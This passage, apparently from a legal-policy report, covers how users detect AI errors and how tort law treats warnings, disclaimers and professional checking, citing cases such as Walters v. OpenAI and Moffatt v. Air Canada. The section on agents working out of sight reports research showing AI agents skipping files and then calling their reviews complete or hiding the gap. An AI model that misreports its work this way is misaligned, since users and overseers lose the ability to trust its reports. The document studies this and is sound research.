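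A programmer can also ask a second AI system to review the code. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports that the best AI reviewers catch about a third of known defects. Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful 78.0% of the time, but it detected only 8.1% of the defects, so a user who finds it helpful could easily overestimate how much it catches. AI reviews don't necessarily improve human checking. In a controlled study that *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites, expert developers with AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time.

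### How often current tools are wrong

Error rates vary with the task and the way researchers count errors. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested ten models on current Australian clinical policy in July 2026. With web search, the models got between 5% and 16% of the questions wrong. The researchers did not rate how much harm the wrong answers could do. In software, a 2025 study cited in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) found security weaknesses in 29.5% of Python snippets that Copilot and similar tools had written for real projects. A security weakness may never cause damage, so this figure isn't comparable with the share of wrong medical answers.

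The most current figure for legal tools comes from a public database, cited by Blanchard and colleagues, that listed 1,434 court cases worldwide involving AI-fabricated material by 14 May 2026. The database includes only errors that somebody found, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI in the same period. The count shows that false citations keep reaching courts, but a lawyer can't use it to estimate how likely the next answer from her research tool is to be wrong.

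### What makes errors easier or harder to find

**Stated confidence.** A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, described in the Blanchard review, people's beliefs about what language models know differed systematically from what the models actually know. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers matched the models' stated confidence to their accuracy.

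Calibration isn't enough, though, because the stated confidence also has to differ between answers. A tool that is right 95% of the time and attaches "95% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the label is no more useful than a published error rate. Even when confidence does vary, users may not benefit. Bo and colleagues, also in the review, tested aids such as highlighting uncertain words with 400 people. The aids reduced reliance on wrong advice in some set-ups but generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad.

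A user can test an answer by asking the question again in different words. In *AusClinBench*, the models gave the same answer to reworded versions of 15 questions between 67% and 93% of the time. If the answer changes, the user has good reason to doubt it, but this test won't catch an error that the model repeats.

In a large experiment by Kim and colleagues, which the Blanchard review singles out, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones. A link makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it seem complete. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a medical experiment in which visual explanations did not eliminate the loss of accuracy that biased AI advice caused among clinicians. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's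 reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers.

A source can mislead too. When the dermatology physicians thought that none of the citations supported a wrong AI answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues did not assign these judgments at random, and physicians already persuaded by the answer may have read the source more generously. Still, links work best against errors that are obvious from the source. A lawyer who follows a link to a nonexistent decision will notice the problem at once, but to catch a false quotation from a real decision, as in the *Farris* appeal, the lawyer has to read the decision closely.

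Skilled users find more errors, but they still miss many. In the programming study, beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Knowing the subject seems to matter more than knowing the tool, so users may not learn to spot errors simply by using AI more.

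Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code, so the comparison doesn't prove that longer checking finds more defects. In interviews before the experiment, one user said of rushed work, "I am more mindless because I just need to get it done." None of these researchers compared tight deadlines with loose ones, so the size of the effect is unknown.

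Rare errors are harder to catch because people stop checking a system that is usually right. The programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the exact numbers mean little, but the pattern fits older research on automation and what the interviewees said about themselves.

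Checking less can also be sensible. If a check takes c minutes, a share p of outputs is wrong and checks catch a share m of errors, finding one error takes an average of c / (p × m) minutes. With five-minute checks that catch 40% of errors, that is 125 minutes when one output in ten is wrong. If the tool improves until only one in a hundred is wrong, it is 1,250 minutes, or almost 21 hours. Users may still be better off with the improved tool even if they stop checking. Out of 1,000 outputs, the worse tool leaves 60 errors when users check every output, while the improved tool leaves 10 when they check none, though the people harmed by those 10 will not expect them.

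Detection rates may well be lower in ordinary use than in the experiments, where errors were frequent. The Pakistani physicians in the error group had flawed advice available in half their cases, the radiologists got wrong suggestions for 30% of the later mammograms, and two-thirds of the programming tasks contained a defect. People who meet errors that often have more reason to stay alert than the user of a tool that is wrong 5% of the time. On the other hand, a doctor has more reason to be careful with a real patient than with a written case.

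### When an agent does the work out of sight

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as opening files, running searches and editing documents, but the user typically reads only the final report. Small error rates add up over many steps. If each of 50 steps has an independent 99% chance of going right and nothing corrects the failures, the whole task goes right only about 60% of the time. A user who wanted to check every step would have to redo much of the work.

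An agent's report may also misdescribe its work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on 12 models five review jobs, including a security audit and the vetting of mathematical proofs. Each set of files was small enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it reached the model. Even by that lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either described the review as complete or did not mention the gap.

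Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more (76.8%), but at least their users knew. Telling agents to divide the work among subordinate agents led them to open more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. These rates don't apply to all agent work, because the researchers made the jobs demanding after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably.

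A user who reads only the final report can't tell that an agent skipped a file. The log of the agent's actions shows this, and Smyth and colleagues used such logs to measure these gaps automatically. An error can therefore be practically invisible to the user but easy for the agent's supplier to flag.

### Who can find which errors

The experiments cover doctors, lay people and programmers, but none measured how often lawyers catch false citations, examined wrong doses separately from other errors, or tested whether readers notice a false summary. Studies of people using a company's own chatbot in real life are rare, according to the Blanchard review. Researchers also seldom measure the time and effort that checking takes, so the figures below are rough estimates, except for the coding time.

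| Error | Who can find it | How | Cost of checking | Known detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Lawyer, opponent or judge; seldom the client | Search a legal database, then read the decision | Minutes to search, longer to read | Unknown |
| Misread scan | Radiologist; not the patient | Read the scan before seeing the AI result, or get a second reader | One more expert reading per scan | With wrong suggestions, radiologists read 20% to 46% of mammograms correctly |
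| Wrong dose | Pharmacist or doctor; the patient only if the dose conflicts with the leaflet | Compare it with a dosing reference and the patient's records | Minutes with the records at hand, otherwise an appointment | Unknown |
| Subtle code flaw | Skilled programmer | Read the code and test unusual cases | About 11 minutes in a short exercise, including repair; far more in a large system | 39% overall, 57% for advanced programmers |
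| False summary of a long document | Anyone able to understand the document; the agent's supplier, if the agent skipped part of it | Read the original, or compare the agent's log with its report | Often hours for the reader, little for an automatic log check | Unknown for readers |

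## What warnings and disclaimers can do

AI companies routinely announce that their systems make mistakes. These announcements may be warnings, disclaimers or both. A warning, such as "this app can miss skin cancer", gives the user information about a risk so that she can avoid it. A disclaimer, such as "we are not liable if this app misses skin cancer", is a contract term under which she agrees to bear a loss that the supplier might otherwise have to pay. Companies often print the two side by side, but courts judge a warning by whether it would help people avoid harm, and a disclaimer by whether the injured person agreed to it and whether the law allows such a term.

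### Which dangers need a warning

Section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, as quoted by Illinois courts, applies to anyone who supplies a "chattel" (a movable physical thing) for others to use. The supplier is liable for physical harm if it knows or has reason to know that the thing is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, has no reason to believe that users will realise this, and fails to take reasonable care to inform them. Under section 2(c) of the Restatement (Third), a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without them. The drafters had physical goods in mind, so applying these rules to an AI system is an analogy unless a court treats software as a product.

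Steenson (1998), in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, explains that a seller must warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about. A developer seldom knows that a particular answer is wrong, but it may know a lot about where its system fails. If the maker of the skin-cancer app has test results showing that the app often misses pale melanomas, it knows of that danger. If it never tested the app on pale melanomas, a claimant can argue that it should have. The supplier of an AI agent may even be able to find the individual error in its own logs.

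Suppliers do not have to warn of a danger that users already recognise. Comment j to section 402A of the Restatement (Second) exempts dangers that are "generally known and recognized", as the Utah Supreme Court noted in 1996, and New York courts do not require a warning when common sense makes a danger apparent. The reasons, according to the Restatement (Third) as quoted by Steenson, are that a warning of an obvious risk rarely adds any safety and that people who see many pointless warnings may start to ignore the important ones. If reasonable people could disagree about whether a risk was obvious, the jury decides.

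A developer could argue that it owes no warning because most people now know that AI systems make mistakes, but that argument depends on how broadly the danger is described. In the Utah case, an officer's protective vest would not stop certain high-velocity ammunition. People generally know that no vest stops every bullet, yet the court left it for trial whether a reasonable user would have recognised the danger from that ammunition. Similarly, the user of a skin app may know that software makes mistakes without knowing that this app does badly on pale moles.

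### Warning of a safer alternative

Even an obvious danger can require a warning if users don't know how to avoid it. Luis Liriano was 17 and had worked in a grocery store's meat department for a week when a meat grinder caught his hand in 1993. The manufacturer, Hobart, had supplied the grinder with a safety guard, but the store had removed it. The machine had no warning that it should be run only with the guard attached.

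In 1998 New York's highest court held that a manufacturer may owe a warning even if the buyer's alteration of a machine rules out a claim about its design. The federal appeals court that had asked for its opinion, the Second Circuit, then applied that holding to the facts in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1999) and upheld the verdict against Hobart. The judges accepted that the danger of meat grinders is widely known, but reasoned that a warning can also inform people that they need not take the risk. They gave the example of a visibly steep road, where a "Danger-Steep Grade" sign adds nothing to what drivers can see, but a sign that also points to a detour is useful. Similarly, a worker might know that a grinder can injure him without knowing that guards exist and that he can ask for one.

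A notice that "AI can make mistakes" warns users of a risk without explaining how to avoid it. A more useful warning would include specific directions. A skin app could tell users which moles to take straight to a doctor, and a legal research tool could link each citation to the court's own copy of the decision and instruct lawyers to open it before filing. Such directions help even people who already distrust AI.

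In their paper *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, Bowbeer and Killoran (1999) objected that the court cited no earlier decision for a duty to warn of safer alternatives, and that such a duty would encourage more labels about obvious hazards. (Bowbeer was then a senior lawyer at the manufacturer 3M.) They also doubted that a label would have helped Liriano, who could not read English, and that doubt seems well founded in his case. The worry about extra labels applies less to AI, because a developer can replace a vague notice with a useful one instead of adding another.

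The jury put 95% of the liability on the store and 5% on Hobart, and after a partial retrial a jury assigned a third of the fault to Liriano. A manufacturer can therefore have a duty to warn of a danger even when it is obvious, and still bear only a small share of the loss.

### Adequate warnings and proof that they matter

Steenson notes that under the Restatement (Third), suppliers should both inform users of a risk and instruct them on how to avoid it. He quotes Minnesota's more specific standard jury instructions, under which a warning must be likely to catch the ordinary user's attention, be understandable to that user, and make the product reasonably safe if followed.

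Suppose the skin app prints "This result may be wrong. Check it before relying on it" in large type under every all-clear. The user will probably see the notice and understand it. But she can follow it only by seeing a doctor after every all-clear, which would defeat the purpose of the app. The same notice under a citation would be practical for a lawyer to follow, because she can look up the case. A general notice can therefore be adequate for errors users can find, but it can't make an undetectable error any safer.

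The claimant also has to show that a better warning would have prevented the harm, which is hard because nobody can observe what she would have done. Some states help her with a "heeding presumption". Once she shows that the warning was inadequate, the court presumes that she would have followed an adequate one, and the defendant must produce evidence that she would not have (Jacobson, 2022). Courts derived the presumption from comment j, which originally favoured sellers by letting them assume that users would follow their warnings.

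The Second Circuit reached a similar result for Liriano, relying on a 1920 New York case about a buggy driven after dark without lights. If leaving something out is careless because it tends to cause a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, the defendant has to show that the omission made no difference. Under this rule, the skin app's company would have to produce evidence that the woman would have ignored advice to see a doctor about a pale mole. It might show that she had ignored the same advice from her own doctor.

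Geistfeld argues in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation* that without the presumption, sellers would have too little incentive to warn of risks they cannot remove. The argument fits AI well because even a carefully designed system will make some errors, and a warning may be the only protection the developer can offer against them.

### Warnings after release

A developer may learn about a fault only after people have started using its system. Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) requires a warning after sale when a reasonable seller would give one, which depends on four conditions:

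1. The seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and may reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. The warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Steenson illustrates the duty with *Hodder v. Goodyear*, a 1988 Minnesota case about wheel rims that could explode during servicing. Only about 134 had exploded over millions of tyre changes, but the explosions usually killed or seriously injured someone. Goodyear had known of problems since the late 1950s, and it kept selling tyres for the rims after it stopped making them. The court held that Goodyear had a continuing duty to warn, but said such a duty arises only in special cases. The Restatement's commentary also recommends caution, because finding and contacting past buyers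 usually takes a lot of work.

Warning users after release is much easier for many AI products. An app company with user accounts can message its users in an afternoon. Suppose it discovers in March that a January update made its skin-check app misread pale moles. If it has kept the pictures, it can find the affected users and advise them to see a doctor. These users could not have detected the error themselves, but they can act on the message while treatment may still work.

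### Four kinds of AI warning

AI warnings differ mainly in how precisely they identify the outputs a user should distrust. The weakest is a standing notice that the system can make mistakes. A published error rate for each task is more informative, and a warning that names a type of case the system often gets wrong is better still. The strongest is a flag on the specific output that is doubtful.

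The figures below are invented to show how much the type of warning matters. Suppose the skin app gives 1,000 all-clears, and ten of those users have melanoma. Assume that a doctor would recognise every melanoma, which is optimistic.

| Warning | Who should see a doctor | Melanomas found | Visits per melanoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This app can make mistakes" | All 1,000 users | 10 | 100 |
| "1% of all-clears are wrong" | All 1,000 users | 10 | 100 |
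| "This app often misses pale melanomas" | 60 users with pale moles | 4 | 15 |
| "We are unsure about this picture. See a doctor." | 50 users with a flagged result | 7 | About 7 |

The published error rate can help a user decide whether to use the app or a more accurate one, provided that the company measured the rate under realistic conditions. It doesn't help her decide which all-clear results to doubt.

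A warning about a specific kind of error helps only if users can recognise the cases it covers. Most people could use a warning that an app is unreliable on pale moles, because they can see whether a mole is pale, but they could do nothing with a warning that it misses a subtype of melanoma that only a laboratory can identify. For the user who asks about fasting, the developer could design the chatbot to flag the conflict if she has already mentioned her ulcer, rather than rely on a warning.

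A flag can turn an undetectable error into a detectable one because, like a bleeding mole, it gives the user a reason to doubt a particular result. A user who ignores it may receive less compensation because she was partly at fault. But three of the ten melanomas in the example carry no flag, and the users who have them may feel safer than they would if the system never flagged anything. Their compensation should not be reduced because other users were warned.

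Flags also lose their value if developers use them too freely. A company that worries about lawsuits could flag every result, which would amount to a standing notice again. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* describes the general problem. A warning costs so little to add that leaving one out can easily look negligent, but as warnings multiply, users may become confused or stop paying attention. Each company bears almost none of the cost of wasting a reader's attention. (Even well-meant signals can fail, as the experiment with highlighted words suggests.)

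Rheingold and Feinglass (1997) opposed the Restatement's suggestions that "information overload" or an obvious danger might narrow the duty to warn. For AI, overload seems a better reason to require selective warnings than to excuse developers from giving any. A developer that can rank outputs by how likely they are to be wrong can put warnings where they are most useful.

### What the terms of service do

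*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, including ChatGPT and Claude, as they stood on 12 February 2026. All the providers made users responsible for whether the output was correct and lawful. OpenAI required users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review "as appropriate". Anthropic stated that people used its services "solely at your own risk" and capped its total liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid.

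Some providers also required an indemnity, which is a promise by the user to cover the provider's losses. Replit's applied to any loss from a user's use of its platform. JetBrains' covered claims relating to the user's inputs and outputs. If such a tool introduced a flaw into software that a programmer then sold, and an injured customer sued the toolmaker, the toolmaker could try to make the programmer cover its losses.

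OpenAI offered business customers an indemnity for certain claims about output, but not if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant citation, filtering or safety features. This condition is easier to defend than a blanket disclaimer, at least where the feature would have exposed the error, because the customer had a practical way to avoid the loss.

Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that companies use contracts to make consumers supervise AI that they "do not and cannot understand". This criticism is strongest for undetectable errors, because a consumer can't keep a promise to evaluate every output if she has no means of evaluating it. The contract term then shifts the loss onto her without making her any safer.

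Treude adds that providers rarely show these obligations in the product itself, so a programmer may see them only when opening an account. That makes them poor warnings, whether or not they are enforceable as contract terms. They also bind, at most, the people who agreed to them. Mrs Lacey never accepted the terms of her lawyers' research tools, and the bystander hit by a self-driving taxi had not agreed to any terms.

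Disclaimers are even less effective against claims for bodily injury. Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third), a seller of a new product cannot use a disclaimer to defeat an otherwise valid product claim for harm to a person, and the PLD bars companies from excluding their liability to victims by contract. Disclaimers therefore matter most when one party to a contract claims financial losses from the other, such as when a law firm sues the maker of its research tool.

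### Walters v. OpenAI

In one of the first American rulings on false AI output, a Georgia trial court gave considerable weight to warnings and disclaimers. In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights organisation. It accurately summarised the passages he pasted in, but when he gave it a link instead, it responded that it could not access the internet. After further attempts, it invented a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the organisation's money. Riehl already had a copy of the complaint, and within about 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

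The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). First, it held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of "actual facts", because OpenAI had repeatedly warned that ChatGPT could be wrong, ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. Second, the court found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and again counted the warnings in the company's favour, along with its efforts to reduce errors. Third, Walters had admitted that he suffered no damage.

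The judge called OpenAI's notices disclaimers, but they worked as warnings in the sense used here. The ruling depended on what Riehl knew, not on whether Walters had agreed to anything.

The decision does not establish a general defence for AI errors. A defamatory statement causes harm when people believe it, and the only known reader did not believe this one. In an injury case, the user is harmed because she believes the output. The court also reasoned that someone like Riehl would not have believed the accusation "without attempting to verify it". He had the document he needed to do so, but the woman with the missed melanoma has nothing comparable to check against.

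The finding on negligence is narrow as well. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a system it knew would produce falsehoods. The court rejected this argument because accepting it would impose strict liability, which Georgia's defamation law does not allow. That reasoning would not defeat a claim under a rule of strict liability for defective products. Walters also did not rebut the testimony of OpenAI's expert, so the court had little reason to doubt the company's account of its precautions.

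Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers *Walters v. OpenAI* too weak a case to offer more than limited lessons. He writes that if notices like OpenAI's are enough to defeat defamation claims, lawsuits of this type have no future. He also sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry standards, because an industry leader largely sets them. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, asks whether courts will keep giving notices the same weight as AI becomes more accurate and people trust it more. Courts probably should not, at least where the company promotes its system as reliable enough to act on.

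### The case for notices

Notices cost little to provide, are usually true, and let people keep using a tool that is helpful but imperfect. The Georgia judge feared that under Walters' theory no company could operate a language model, however careful it was. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, argues that the ruling encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check what they publish.

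This argument is persuasive when the user can check. A journalist who prints an accusation without looking at the court file has skipped an easy precaution, and her carelessness is harder to excuse if she was warned. Even a user who can't check may benefit from an honest account of the risks. Someone who lives hours from the nearest doctor might reasonably prefer an app that misses some melanomas to no examination. But she needs to know roughly how many it misses, which she can't learn from a notice that the app "can make mistakes."

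However, because notices are cheap, a company might rely on them when it could have made its product safer. One sentence in comment j to section 402A states that a product is not defective if it carries a warning and is safe when the user follows the warning. Some courts have taken this to mean that a manufacturer who warns of a hazard need not remove it, even when it could do so easily. Owen (2004), in *The Puzzle of Comment j*, argues that these courts misread the sentence and that it applies only to products such as food, alcohol and medicines, whose dangers no designer can remove. Makers of ordinary products must still take all reasonable steps to design out substantial hazards.

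A developer might also argue that its notice lowers what consumers expect, because Comment i, reprinted in InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness*, treats a product as unreasonably dangerous only if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. But the comment also distinguishes good whiskey, which everyone knows can make people drunk, from whiskey contaminated with a dangerous amount of fusel oil. In the same way, someone who knows that skin apps make mistakes has not accepted the risk that an app will assess a blurred photograph when it could easily have asked for another.

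## When a professional or a business was expected to check

Many AI outputs pass through a doctor, a lawyer or a company before they reach the person they may harm. Suppliers have long argued that they can leave the final check to such an intermediary. American courts accept this argument under two doctrines, both based on the assumption that the intermediary can judge the risk.

### Warning the professional

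Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, a company that properly warns physicians about a prescription drug or medical device is generally not liable for failing to warn patients. *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* (Duffourc and Gerke, 2024) explains that the duty to warn passes to the physician, who must use independent medical judgment to assess the dangers and tell the patient about them. Washington's Supreme Court wrote in 2022 that every state has adopted some version of the doctrine.

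The sophisticated-user doctrine frees a supplier from warning members of a trade about dangers the trade already knows. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a certified air-conditioning technician sued over a toxic gas that forms when a common refrigerant gets hot. The California Supreme Court ruled against him because trained technicians knew or should have known of the danger, whether or not he personally knew. A related rule lets a supplier rely on a knowledgeable buyer, such as an employer, to warn its own workers, if that reliance is reasonable.

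Both doctrines make sense for a drug that is dangerous to people with kidney disease. The maker warns the doctor, who checks the patient's records and prescribes something else. The maker could not have done this, because it has never seen the patient.

A doctor can use some warnings about AI in the same way. If a developer discloses that its cancer test does badly on tissue with a certain stain, she can see the stain and order a second reading. But unless the system also gives reasons for its results, an overall error rate is no more use to her in judging a particular result than it is to the skin app's users. Duffourc and Gerke call systems that don't give reasons "black-box AI" and note that their errors can be difficult or impossible for users to recognise. The doctor can still tell the patient the error rate, but she can't evaluate the risk in that patient's case, although she was trusted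 with the warning for that purpose.

Under American medical device law, software for diagnosis or treatment is likely to count as a regulated device when the doctor can't "independently review the basis" for its output. Courts could limit the learned-intermediary doctrine in the same way, so that a developer could rely on the doctor only for risks she can assess.

The doctrine also applies only to claims about missing warnings, so it doesn't protect a developer from a claim that the system's design was defective. The developer may still have a duty to warn the hospital, too. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a case about a surgical robot, Washington's Supreme Court held that warning the surgeons did not excuse the maker from warning the hospital that bought the machine. That makes sense for AI as well, because a hospital can compare results across thousands of patients and notice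 a pattern of errors that no single doctor would see. The skin-cancer app has no intermediary, so its maker can't use the doctrine.

### Lawyers

Courts have been strict with lawyers who file AI drafts unchecked. In the *Farris* appeal, a staff member uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, and the lawyer, Steven Howe, then spent six hours working on the draft it produced. The Sixth Circuit judges first became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found that the brief contained false quotations and stated the opposite of one decision's actual outcome. It also cited a case as one that lacked evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, although the defendant in that case had conceded that he did.

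Howe, who had no disciplinary record in 40 years of practice, accepted full responsibility and said he had never used CoCounsel for an appeal brief before. The court replied that the duty to verify citations and legal propositions applies "no matter the tools attorneys use", even when the tool comes from a trusted legal publisher. Relying on staff to supervise the AI's work did not meet that duty, even though the cited cases were real. The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, referred him for possible discipline and removed him from the case. Farris got a new lawyer and a new briefing schedule, which delayed his appeal.

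Another Sixth Circuit panel had recently sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers over more than two dozen fake citations, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a reply brief. AI had largely written the brief and nobody had verified it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026). The court had earlier declined to adopt a special rule for generative AI because lawyers already had to check their filings for accuracy.

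Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026), in *When the Tool Breaks*, point out that Howe lost his fee and Farris lost his lawyer, while Thomson Reuters, which sells CoCounsel, was not a party to any proceeding. They want courts to hold such vendors strictly liable for a design defect if the vendor chose a system that can invent text when it could feasibly have offered one that can't. As further grounds for liability, they argue that marketing a tool as reliable creates a warranty, and that a vendor which knows its tool's error rate but advertises reliability has not adequately warned lawyers. They would treat a lawyer's failure to verify as comparative fault, which reduces what the vendor owes, rather than as a superseding cause, a later event that would relieve the vendor of all liability. They also reject the learned-intermediary defence where the vendor's marketing has discouraged lawyers from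 assessing the risk.

A lawyer can easily check a citation, and she takes personal responsibility for a brief when she signs it. If she could pass the cost of a false citation to the AI vendor, she might check less.

This reply justifies the sanctions, but it doesn't settle who should compensate a client. A lawyer owes the duty that comes with the signature to the court, and can breach it while using a badly designed tool. Comparative fault would still leave a careless lawyer with a large share of the loss. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, accepts that for legal and financial AI, either the developer or the adviser may be the one who can avoid the loss most cheaply.

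The design argument also fits some of the errors in *Farris* better than others. A program could compare each quotation word for word with the cited decision and block the ones that don't appear there. That comparison would miss the error when a decision upheld a sentence enhancement and the draft says the opposite, because catching it requires understanding the decision. Farris suffered a delay, not a physical injury or damage to property, so a product claim of his own would face the limits described earlier. A law firm suing over the vendor's promises might have a better chance.

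### Doctors

Malpractice law holds doctors to the standard of their profession, but medicine often allows more than one acceptable course. Duffourc and Gerke explain that a doctor who uses black-box AI will generally not be negligent if a considerable number of respected colleagues would support the treatment.

| AI recommends | Doctor's decision | If the patient is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | Follows it | Probably not liable, even if the AI was wrong |
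| Usual treatment | Chooses an unusual one | At risk, because few colleagues would support it |
| Unusual treatment | Follows it | At risk, because few colleagues would support it |
| Unusual treatment | Chooses the usual one | Probably not liable, even if the AI was right |

The AI's advice hardly affects whether a doctor is liable. Price, Gerke and Cohen pointed out in *JAMA* in 2019 that the safest way for a doctor to use AI is therefore to confirm what she would have done anyway. Patients then gain little from a system that is good at spotting unusual cases. If following the AI became normal practice, however, a doctor would need a good reason to override it.

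Diagnosis is harder because the result can depend on which colleagues the court compares the professional with. Suppose a radiologist accepts an AI's false all-clear on a scan. Most colleagues would have read the scan correctly without AI, but most would also have missed the problem after seeing the AI's result, as the automation bias trials suggest can happen. If the court compares her with unaided colleagues, she bears the risk of the AI's error. If it compares her with colleagues who saw the same result, a weakness shared by the whole profession becomes an excuse. The second comparison is fairer to her, but it makes the hospital's conduct more important, since the hospital could have had her read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

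Hospitals owe patients a duty of care, separate from the doctor's, when they select and maintain an AI system, train staff and set rules for its use. A patient may find it easier to prove that the hospital did these things carelessly than that one doctor was careless in missing one error. Most states also let a jury infer negligence if the injury doesn't normally happen without negligence and the provider had exclusive control of whatever caused it. AI errors fit that rule poorly, because even a carefully tested system makes some mistakes and the developer often keeps control of the software.

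### A business and its own customers

Businesses have also argued that their customers should have checked. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that he could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page on the airline's website that said the discount was not available after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

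He took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him, and that he could have found the correct policy through the link. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It also found that the airline had not explained why customers should have to "double-check" one part of its website against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages, or C$812 with interest and fees.

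Moffatt could have found this error with one click, but the tribunal did not fault him for not checking. He had no reason to think the page more reliable than the chatbot, since both came from the airline, which sets its own fares. A lawyer with an AI draft, by contrast, knows that the authority is the published decision. A user can therefore reasonably skip even a very quick check if the business that answers her is the natural authority on the question.

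Moffatt could recover a purely financial loss because his claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements to people entitled to rely on them. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal might have been less sympathetic to a travel agent who booked such fares every week.

### Errors that no care would catch

In all of these disputes, somebody could have caught the error. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) considers what happens to negligence law when the user can't. Negligence law assumes that some level of care would have prevented the harm. Some AI does things people can do themselves, such as a car's vision system identifying dogs and buses, and anyone watching can tell when it is wrong. Other systems look for patterns that people can't see. A doctor who receives an unexpected diagnosis from such a system has no principled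 basis for contradicting it, and must accept or reject it "almost as an article of faith".

Waiting for errors to emerge may not help either. A wrong diagnosis usually becomes clear eventually, though often through the injury itself, while a wrong personalised treatment may never be recognised as wrong, because nobody knows how the patient would have done on a different one.

Selbst concludes that whether the user acted reasonably depends on the decision to use AI at all. If that decision was reasonable, perhaps because the system makes fewer mistakes than people, the user can't be negligent for missing an error that no human could detect. Holding her liable anyway would in effect be strict liability. Courts must then choose between strict liability and no liability, and Selbst thinks they are unlikely to choose strict liability for all AI errors. AI could then reduce injuries while leaving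 the people it still injures without a negligence claim.

Better explanations would help with some errors. Selbst describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern was real, probably because people with asthma sought help earlier and received emergency treatment, but treating them as low-risk would have been dangerous. A doctor who could see the role of asthma in the prediction would know to overrule it. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, she would not know whether the link was an error or a discovery. Experience may help too, since staff at Duke's hospitals developed new intuitions about a sepsis-detection system after working with it for a while.

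The argument is convincing for individual users but weaker for organisations. A hospital decides whether to adopt an AI system, when the system should raise an alarm, and whether to keep using it after bad results, and it can be careless in any of these decisions. Selbst also largely sets aside product liability claims against developers. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on AI agents and negligence, argues that courts should not excuse a developer just because the exact way its system caused the harm was new or obscure.

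### Blaming the nearest person

Selbst also worries about the opposite outcome, in which courts blame users for failing to do what people can't reliably do. Some partly automated cars drive themselves until they run into trouble, and then the driver has to take over, but people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then reacting within seconds. Medical software can produce so many alerts that doctors start to ignore them, and it keeps a record showing that they ignored the one that mattered. Fewer people will use such systems if the law demands exceptional attention, but more injuries will go uncompensated if it demands only what an average person can manage.

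The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Selbst applies the idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But human limits don't fully explain that case, because federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and also criticised Uber's safety practices.

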